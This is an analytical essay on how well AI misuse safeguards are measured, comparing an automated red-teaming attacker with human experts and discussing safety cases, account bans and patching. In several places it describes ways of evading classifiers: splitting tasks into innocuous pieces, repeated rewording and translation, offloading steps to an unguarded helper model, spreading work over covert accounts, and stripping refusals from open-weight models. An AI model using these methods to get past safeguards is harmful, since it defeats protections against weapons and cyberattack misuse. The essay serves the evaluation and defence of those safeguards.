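The largest gap came from a test of whether attackers could extract a model's private reasoning. Claude models reason privately before they answer, and Anthropic uses classifiers to keep users from extracting this reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy. Testers gave the target model problems in mathematics, science and programming, tried to make it reveal its reasoning, and scored each leak by how complete it was. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many.

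That ratio compares a single first success on each side, and the timing of a first success depends heavily on luck. If each side had a small, constant chance of producing a leak per request, a measured ratio of 235 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true advantage of 6-fold to about 9,000-fold. A later result is better evidence: by the time Anvil had also sent 102,200 requests, it had succeeded on at least 38 of its 76 tasks.

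The experts must have used scripts for most of their requests, because they sent about one per second over the little more than 27 hours they took to find their first leak. The exercise therefore compared Anvil with people who had software of their own. Over the whole exercise, the experts sent about 2.04 million requests and Anvil sent about 132,000, and the worst leaks on each side were about equally severe. Anthropic concludes that Anvil's main advantages are its efficiency and the number of tasks it can cover.

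#### Unequal information

Some of Anvil's advantage may come from being able to probe the classifier's scores, which an ordinary customer usually can't see. Anthropic's previous automated attacker could go back to an earlier point in a conversation and try again, but it had no tool for probing the scores and fewer ways to explore complicated strategies. On a set of 124 cyberattack tasks, it completed 75 and Anvil completed 118 on a similar budget.

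People also do better with more access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers unprotected models and early versions of the company's safeguards, and reports that deeper access helped them find more sophisticated weaknesses. Comparing the skill of Anvil and the human experts would therefore mean giving both the same tools, and those tools would exclude classifier scores if the aim were to predict what outsiders can do.

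#### Which people to compare with

Human attackers differ widely in skill. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the results of a 2025 contest in which 339 people attacked an earlier Claude model through more than 300,000 chats. Only four teams got past all eight levels, and only one of them used a clearly universal jailbreak. An automated attacker could easily beat the average participant in that contest and still be worse than the winners, the attackers a developer should worry about.

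Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing Anvil with the best entries, but the best entry in a bounty still comes from whoever chose to take part. Anthropic said it hoped to stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers with large teams, and such teams don't enter bug bounties. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers" because attackers keep adapting.

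Results from other automated attackers are mixed. GPT-Red also beat human competitors by a wide margin, but again a developer was testing its own system. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people did better than the automated search, although the search used older models and the people had the advantage of numbers. Nobody outside Anthropic has yet repeated the Anvil comparison.

### Strategies that only people found

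Anthropic sampled the attack logs of Anvil and the human testers, had Claude summarize the method behind each attack, and grouped the summaries into 54 clusters of similar strategies:

| Who used the strategy | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Both | 30 |
| Only people | 18 |
| Only Anvil | 6 |

People therefore used 48 of the strategies and Anvil used 36. Anvil had the higher success in the biology test but the narrower range.

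An automated attacker can succeed on more goals than human attackers while finding fewer strategies, because it needs only one strategy that works on each goal. Suppose an automated attacker has one strategy that works on nine goals out of ten, while a group of people has six strategies that each work on a different goal. The automated attacker's success rate is 90% and the people's is 60%. The developer then trains its classifier to block the automated attacker's strategy. The automated attacker's rate falls to zero, but if the fix doesn't affect the other six strategies, the people still succeed on 60% of the goals. A developer who tested only with the automated attacker would think it had solved the problem.

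The strategies that only people used were less effective, with a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. Anthropic could reasonably treat the human-only strategies as less urgent, although a strategy's score also depends on who carries it out. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, so it might also score higher than people did on the 18 it missed. Anthropic could test this by giving Anvil those strategies as opening suggestions. A real adversary could also read about them online and give them to a capable model.

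The overlap also allows a rough guess at how many strategies both sides missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tags in a second. Here, people had found 30 of Anvil's 36 strategies, or 83%. If they found 83% of all the strategies that exist, their 48 imply a total of about 58:

estimated total = 48 × 36 ÷ 30 = 57.6

The two sides found 54 strategies between them, so this would leave about four undiscovered. The true number is probably higher. The method assumes that strategies that are hard for people to find are no harder than average for Anvil, but Claude learned much of what it can do from human writing and probably misses many of the same strategies people do. If researchers suggested some of the shared strategies to Anvil, the overlap is also larger than it would have been had Anvil searched alone, which lowers the estimate further.

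These counts depend on how finely Claude divided the strategies. For example, requests in French and requests in Swahili could be one cluster or two. A sample of the logs can also miss a strategy that somebody used. Modest changes to the clusters might change the exact figures of 18 and 6, but would not change the general finding that people had more strategies of their own than Anvil did.

Anvil runs many sessions, but they all use the same family of models and tend to produce similar ideas. A bounty brings in people with different training, languages and hobbies. Developers who want both coverage and speed could keep paying people to look for new strategies, and use the automated attacker to work out how much damage each strategy can do.

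### Successes with a helper model

The cybersecurity test shows how much a scoring rule can change a comparison with human attackers. The target had to carry out an attack in a simulated environment without setting off its classifiers. Six tasks and four versions of the target made 24 pairs. Outside experts tried 22 of them and reported success on 11.

Anthropic checked the logs and found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run the attack code. It didn't count those nine because it requires the guarded target to carry out every step itself. Anvil met this requirement on all 24 pairs, and its first success on each took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

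| Rule | Experts | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| The guarded target must do every step | 2 of 22 | 24 of 24 |
| Help from another model is allowed | 11 of 22 | 24 of 24 |

Anvil does better under either rule, but the experts' success rate is 9% under the first and 50% under the second.

Anthropic's rule measures whether an attacker can get a protected model to perform a complete attack. This is useful for designing the classifier, because each success exposes something it should have blocked. The looser rule measures whether an attacker can complete the attack using the protected model along with other resources. It is closer to how misuse would happen, because real adversaries can use any model they like. An adversary could ask the protected model only for pieces that look harmless, such as an explanation of how a program handles memory, and leave the incriminating parts to the helper.

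The looser rule has its own flaw, which is that the helper might have managed alone. If it could, the experts' success reveals nothing about the protected model. Testers can separate the two by also running the helper by itself:

contribution of the target = success rate with target and helper − success rate with helper alone

Suppose the experts succeed on 50% of tasks with both models. If the helper alone succeeds on 45%, the protected model adds only 5 percentage points and its safeguards are working. If the helper alone succeeds on 5%, the protected model adds 45 points, and its safeguards are failing even if it never performs a complete attack. Anthropic's count of 2 in 22 would be the same in both cases.

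The stricter rule may also understate the experts' skill. People who find an easy way to finish a task have little reason to look for a harder one, so the experts might have had more than two successes if the stricter rule had applied from the start. Still, two outside expert teams failed to find a universal jailbreak for the strongest targets, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, after more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests.

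Most cyberattack tasks took Anvil 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards switched off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold. Tasks take effort even without safeguards, so a tester who reported only the second range would overstate how much effort went into getting past them. Anvil still completed most of the tasks with the protected Opus 5. On ExploitBench, the hardest set, it needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task.

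### From test scores to real traffic

The best reason to trust an attacker's score would be that real attacks succeed less often when the score improves. Developers rarely know how often real attacks succeed, but Anthropic had an estimate for attempts to extract hidden reasoning through its API, the interface that programmers use to send requests to its models. As it updated its classifiers, it compared this estimate with a static test and with an adaptive test by Anvil:

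| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Static: recorded attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive: requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Adaptive: the same for Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Real traffic: success rate of extraction, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Real traffic: the same for Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All the measures improved, but by very different amounts. The static miss rate fell to about an eightieth of its earlier value, while Anvil's task became only three to three and a half times as expensive. Real extraction on Opus 5 fell by a little more than half, so the static result alone would have greatly overstated the improvement there. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the first version of Franco's study, was done outside the company and similarly found that fixed disguises had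 almost stopped working and that most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted.

Anvil's score matched the direction of change in real misuse, but it can't be converted into a rate of real misuse. The cost of attacking Fable 5.1 tripled, and real extraction fell to zero. The cost of attacking Opus 5.5 rose slightly more, but the real-traffic figures are for Opus 5, a different model, where extraction continued. Only Fable 5.1 appears in both measures, and one model isn't enough to show how much real misuse a given increase in cost prevents.

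Anthropic warns that it made other improvements over the same period, so Anvil can't account for all of the fall in real attacks. A score can still be a good predictor without being the cause. The shared trend is a harder problem, because any two measures that both improve for a few months will be correlated, even if one would be useless for predicting the other next year. Anthropic could test Anvil's predictions more rigorously by using it to rank several classifier versions before release, then checking whether real extraction follows the same order. A version that Anvil rated worse than the previous one would be especially informative.

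Anvil's test also resembled the conditions in which the classifiers it measured were trained. The researchers kept a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Using the library cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and ranked the versions in the same order of strength. But sessions that start from known strategies measure how hard those strategies have become to use, and a developer who chooses classifiers by this score will tend to choose the ones that block those strategies. The real-traffic figures are valuable because real attackers don't start from the library.

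Real traffic is also an imperfect standard. A provider can count only the attempts it recognizes, and the cleverest ones may look like ordinary use. When a safeguard improves, attackers may also give up or move to another company's model, which changes who is left in the data. If the observed rate is 0% over 100 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the 3 ÷ n rule.

Reasoning extraction is also a favorable case for this comparison, because people try it often enough to measure. Serious attempts at biological misuse are much rarer, and a developer might never learn that one had succeeded. Agreement between Anvil and real traffic on reasoning leaks is some evidence that Anvil's scores are informative about other kinds of misuse, but people who try to extract reasoning have different goals and skills from those who attempt biological misuse.

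Real adversaries also have to avoid being caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, influence operations, fraud, cyberattacks and biological misuse. In one case, which Tom's Hardware covers in *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*, the actors used covert accounts and US proxies to get around regional blocks.

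Anvil's methods would be easy to notice if they came from a single account. In the cybersecurity tests, it either divided a task into harmless-looking parts or kept rewording and translating one request until the classifier let it through. More than 84% of its sessions included at least five such tries in a row. A provider that watches for repeated near-misses could close an account long before its 2,800th message, so Anvil's success rate may overstate what one careless attacker could do. But a state with hundreds of covert accounts could spread the same messages among them.

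### Safeguards on the attacking model

Anvil succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model, which agrees with what Panfilov and colleagues found for open-weight attackers. In principle, anyone who can use a strong model to attack another one could get the same improvement. Anthropic therefore also tested Anvil with the attacking model's own safeguards switched on. The safeguards blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions, 85% of them on the first request.

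This is good evidence that an ordinary customer can't just ask Claude to do what Anvil does, but weaker evidence about a determined one. About 3% of sessions still got through, and Anvil didn't try to disguise its purpose from the model it runs on. An adversary could first jailbreak the attacking model, or have it write messages without revealing what they are for.

Adversaries can avoid the problem by downloading an open-weight model and removing its refusals. Often someone else has already done this. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) tested a public version of Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, that somebody had altered in this way. A grading model scored every reply three times and found harmful assistance in 470 of 663 judgments for the altered version (71%) and in 26 of 663 for Google's official release (4%). The questions left out biology and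 medicine. The result shows that refusals are easy to remove, but answering a harmful question takes less skill than breaking a well-defended model, and a model of this size would probably be a much weaker attacker than Claude.

The safeguards on Claude therefore help most while the best open-weight models are much worse at attacking than the best closed ones. As open models improve, an adversary loses less by using them. Even a small one may already be useful for practice. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* discusses jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and then used successfully on leading systems. An unguarded model can also serve as the helper in the cybersecurity test, writing whatever code the protected target refuses to write.

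Anthropic's results with an unguarded Claude as the attacker apply to an adversary with an unrestricted model as good as Anthropic's own. Few people outside the leading companies have one. To estimate what everyone else could do, Anthropic could give Anvil's tools to the strongest open-weight model, with its refusals removed and no access to classifier scores, and repeat the test whenever a better model comes out.

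## From a measured budget to a claim about risk

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how often people will misuse it. An attack test shows only what one attacker had to spend to break it. To get from that cost to a claim about misuse, the developer needs an argument with several premises:

1. Breaking the target costs the tested attacker at least b.
2. Real adversaries are no more efficient than the tested attacker.
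3. Few adversaries would spend b.
4. The deployed system resists attack as well as the tested one.
5. Therefore, misuse through this route will be rare.

The test gives direct evidence about the attacker's cost. Most of the evidence for the other premises has to come from somewhere else.

### What would support each premise

If a break takes b queries on average, some breaks will take far fewer. Suppose every query has the same small chance of working and the average is 3,000. About 10% of attackers would then succeed within 316 queries, and 1% within 30. When many people attack a model, the harm comes from those who succeed early by luck, so the developer should report a budget within which almost no run succeeds. If about 300 runs all fail within a budget, the 3 ÷ n rule gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs would succeed within it.

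The premise about efficiency is harder to support. A test gives an upper limit on the smallest budget that could break the model, since a better attacker might need less, but the argument requires a lower limit. The developer can narrow the problem by specifying which kind of attacker the claim covers. It's plausible that no hobbyist attacks more efficiently than Anvil, which beat the best entries in Anthropic's bug bounties. The same claim about a government agency would need much better evidence, and the developer would have to recheck any such claim when stronger attacking models come out.

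Whether few adversaries would spend b depends on people, so useful evidence includes what criminals earn from similar crimes, how long past offenders kept trying, and what else adversaries could do with the same money or time. If they could get the same help from an unprotected open-weight model for less than b, they will probably use that instead. The argument's conclusion that misuse of the tested model would be rare would then be correct, but the harm might still happen.

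The deployed system often differs from the tested one, even though this is the easiest thing for developers to check. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) relied partly on tests of earlier classifiers. The production classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might be less robust. Anthropic also exempts some vetted customers from the classifiers, so an adversary who stole such a customer's access key would avoid the classifiers entirely.

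A difference between the test and a real attack can also favor the defender. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes more conservative treatment for accounts the company considers higher risk. A test from an ordinary account would therefore understate how well GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, resists an attacker whose account OpenAI has already flagged.

### A small chance and many adversaries

Even if all four premises are true, "rare" depends on how many people try. Suppose 1,000 adversaries attack a model and each has an independent 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

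1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 = 63%

To bring this below 5%, the developer would have to cut each adversary's chance of success to about 1 in 19,500. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of adversaries may be good enough against fraud, where one more success does limited damage, but inadequate against a biological weapon.

The same average chance of success can describe very different situations. If 999 of the 1,000 adversaries always fail and one always succeeds, the average is still 0.1%, but a success is certain. If instead all 1,000 rely on the same public jailbreak, which has a 0.1% chance of working, there is a 99.9% chance of no successes and a 0.1% chance of 1,000. The expected number of successes is one in every case.

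Prompt injection lets a single adversary reach many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the email worked on 1% of the assistants that read it, the adversary would compromise about ten of them, and it wouldn't matter which ones.

### A safety case built on red-team effort

Engineers in other industries use a safety case to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which begins "A structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it can't help anyone cause a given harm. If it can, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will stop people from using it that way.

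Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an argument of this kind for an imaginary developer. The adversary is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means more than two weeks of work towards some large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the assistant adds less than a threshold amount of expected harm, T, and proceeds like this:

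1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get the protected assistant to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).
3. The developer plots the number of answers each red-teamer obtained against the time spent evading safeguards. The combined curves, after adjustments for safeguards such as account bans, give E(r), the extra time needed to get r answers.
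4. Experts estimate how many attempts people make each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success does, and how likely an attempt is to succeed without the assistant.
5. Tests of the unprotected model help the experts estimate how much it would improve a novice's chances.
6. The developer combines these figures in an "uplift model" to calculate how much harm the protected assistant adds.

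The uplift model treats safeguards as a delay. If a novice with the unprotected assistant makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r ÷ Q days. With safeguards, the novice makes the same progress in r ÷ Q + E(r) days:

chance of success after r ÷ Q + E(r) days, protected = chance of success after r ÷ Q days, unprotected

The expected harm per year is then:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

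The average is over how long different people persist. Subtracting the risk without any assistant gives the harm that the assistant adds.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose people make 100 attempts a year, and 5% of those who persist long enough succeed:

| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.1 |
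| Unprotected assistant | 40 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Protected assistant | 100 | 10% | 0.5 |

The red team found that the safeguards add 60 days. The unprotected assistant would add 2.4 successes a year, and the protected one adds 0.4. Multiplying either rate by the damage per success gives the added damage per year, which can be compared with T.

Clymer and colleagues also want the red team to keep working after release, because many more people can then search for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold T, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. They simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, and with their example figures the risk took three months to exceed T, so a one-month response was fast enough. It would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause within days of getting a jailbreak, a problem they leave open.

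#### The weakest inputs

In the invented example, the assumption that 10% would persist for 100 days matters as much as anything the red team measured. If the true figure is 20%, the protected assistant adds 0.9 successes a year instead of 0.4. No attack test could show which figure is right. Clymer and colleagues would estimate it by surveying experts, who have few real cases to learn from.

The number of attempts is about as uncertain, but the risk model keeps it fixed, even though a capable assistant might tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. The risk model also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without the safeguards. Real novices could skip the questions that the safeguards block best and look for those answers in a textbook or another language model, in which case the measured delay would be longer than the real one.

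Some design choices, by contrast, make the measured delay more likely to underestimate the delay for a novice working alone. The red-teamers may tackle the easiest requests first, while a novice needs particular answers at particular times. The developer also takes the sensible precautions of hiring red-teamers for their skill, paying them for successes, and keeping anyone with shares in the company off the team.

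Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer could make all of them cautious. They call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn that too much caution would raise false alarms. I would trust the model more for comparing two safeguards than for deciding whether the risk is below T, because many errors in the experts' estimates affect both safeguards alike.

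This model measures effort in a person's time, so an automated attacker's result still has to be converted into that time. A novice who has the attacker's software might run 3,000 queries in an afternoon, but one who had to build the software first might never finish.

### Jailbreaks that people share

The uplift model treats each attempt as independent, so every novice has to get past the safeguards separately. One published jailbreak breaks that assumption. In the public contest that Anthropic describes in its 2025 report, the few people who got past the classifiers on all eight questions needed about 50 hours on average and at least 33. If one of them had posted the method and 1,000 people had used it, 50 hours of searching would have worked out to three minutes per user.

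Even if few adversaries would spend b, that then offers little protection, because only one person has to spend it. That person needn't be malicious, since plenty of people look for jailbreaks as a hobby and post what they find. If 500 hobbyists each spent an hour a week, their weekly total would be ten times the 50-hour average. But nobody in the contest succeeded in less than 33 hours, so many people working an hour each may achieve much less than one person's sustained work.

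Anthropic considers public and private jailbreaks separately. It regards a public universal jailbreak as the most important threat. It thinks a private one is less likely to help an adversary for long, because the adversary would have to find it well before hobbyists and bounty hunters did. Someone selling it on the black market would also have to avoid every buyer who might report it.

The company also pays people to report jailbreaks, with a top reward of $26,000, or $520 an hour for a 50-hour search. Someone who finds a jailbreak could sell it instead, and Clymer and colleagues' novice, who has up to $30,000 to spend, could slightly outbid the top reward. A seller could also take money from several buyers before claiming the reward.

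### Bans, monitoring and patches

In most laboratory tests, the attacker can fail thousands of times without consequences, and the target never changes. A real provider can close accounts, report people to the police and fix the weakness being exploited. All of these make an attack harder or riskier.

Account bans can be a serious obstacle to an adversary or a trivial one, depending on how well the provider checks identities. Suppose breaking the model takes 3,000 queries and the provider closes each account after 50, so the adversary needs 60 accounts. If each of the 59 replacements takes two hours to set up, the bans add 118 hours of work. If the adversary can instead buy stolen accounts for $5 each, the bans add $295.

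The bans may add no protection if the adversary developed the attack on another model or bought it, because a finished attack that needs 40 queries can be run from one account. The 60-account figure applies only to someone who does the whole search on the provider's system.

Clymer and colleagues suggest testing account bans separately. The main red team keeps its accounts, but the developer tells the team when it would have lost one and adds the time needed to replace it. Another team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. Since testers can't legally buy stolen identities, experts have to adjust the estimate.

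Patches limit how long a jailbreak lasts, so an adversary may need more than one. Suppose a project needs 60 answers and the adversary can use three a day, so it takes 20 days. One jailbreak is enough if the provider never patches it, but the adversary needs 20 jailbreaks if the provider patches each one a day after its first use. The provider has to notice a jailbreak to patch it, and a careful adversary with a private jailbreak will try to avoid detection.

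A red-teamer could also distort the test by using one jailbreak to answer every question before the developer patches it. To prevent this, Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer patch the test system every 24 hours or after every three successful answers, whichever comes first.

Anthropic used about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming to measure how well patches work. After it trained a new classifier on variations of the attacks in the older half, the success rate of the attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deployment could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless material, with false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

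The people who wrote the newer attacks had never faced the patched classifier, so this was a static test and gives little evidence of how well the classifier would resist attackers who adapt to the patch. Some weaknesses also need more than a patch. *Strengthening our safeguards* describes a universal jailbreak from government testers that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because blocking that one exploit would have left similar ones open.

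From this evidence, Anthropic expected in 2025 that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a 90-day project, that could mean 9 to 18 usable days. At three answers a day, an adversary could collect 27 to 54 answers, and Anthropic assumes in its threat model that a weapons project needs dozens of queries. The adversary would have to find each new jailbreak in time and might get worse answers than an unprotected model would give, but at the estimated rate, the safeguards would still delay such a project more than prevent it.

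### Official guidance and expert time

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a five-step plan. The developer states which adversary and which harm the safeguards must stop, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence before and after release, and argues that the evidence is sufficient. Stating the requirement first makes it harder to choose, after testing, an adversary whom the safeguards happen to stop. Clymer and colleagues, three of whom work at UK AISI, follow this plan in their example.

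How much the institute's results matter depends on what they are compared with. The time its experts needed to find a jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models, which is strong evidence of improvement. But even the longer time was only several hours, which adds little to a project that takes more than two weeks, as Clymer and colleagues define an attempt. A novice would need longer than the institute's experts, unless an expert published the method.

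The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The time experts need to break a model's safeguards also doesn't rise steadily from one release to the next, as the institute showed when it quickly broke GPT-5.6's safeguards against cyberattacks.

### What developers report

System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, are most useful when they give attack success rates for several numbers of attempts, with and without safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer, VentureBeat reports that extra safeguards lowered the success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. From these figures, but not from a single-attempt rate, a company worried about a persistent attacker can see that the safeguards helped and that the attacker would still usually succeed.

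In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic combines several kinds of test:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls to the target per run | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
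| Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

A test capped at 400 calls could easily miss breaks that a longer attack would find. Anvil usually needed at least 1,000 messages for a cyberattack task with safeguards on, though the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the tasks and attackers differed.

Trajectory Labs obtained four working exploits, but a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 added little risk in those cases.

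The card's prompt-injection tests come closer to real use than many others because they include the way the product passes some blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic says it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. It claims to have found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its failure rate was about a fifth of Sol's. OpenAI also cites internal and external jailbreak testing for its conclusion that Astra is "significantly more robust". These results support ranking the two models on OpenAI's tests, but they don't show how many people will get past Astra's safeguards.

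### Which claims the evidence supports

Claims about risk need more premises than claims about a particular test, so the same results can support one and not the other:

| Claim | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Version 2 costs this attacker three times as much to break as version 1" | Strong | Testers can measure it directly, given the same goals, tools and judge and enough runs |
| "The new classifier blocks this known technique over 99% of the time" | Strong for that technique | Variations and new techniques may still work |
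| "Version 2 is more robust than version 1" | Moderate | It needs agreement among different attackers, including some that played no part in training |
| "A novice would need weeks to break it" | Weak to moderate | A novice may be able to use someone else's jailbreak |
| "Misuse through this route will be rare" | Weak to moderate | It depends on how many people try and how long they persist |
| "Nobody has got past the safeguards in real use" | Weak | The provider can count only the misuse it recognizes |
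| "The model cannot be jailbroken" | None | Failed attacks can't rule out a better one |

Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after a dispute with the US government. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that a new classifier blocked the known technique behind the dispute "in over 99% of cases".

When a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only public information, according to SecurityWeek. The company added that a review of recent usage had found no case of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. An outsider with the transcripts could check the reply about the specific outputs. The review is harder to assess, because reviewers may also miss a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers.

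Developers could make their risk claims easier to judge by stating before the test what result would stop a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic doesn't do this for biological capabilities. The scores rise with each model, and the company then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good, but wants to know what score would have changed them. For safeguards, a developer might commit in advance to delaying release if more than 1% of runs break the target within 3,000 queries. Outsiders could then check whether the developer kept to that number, even if they disputed it.
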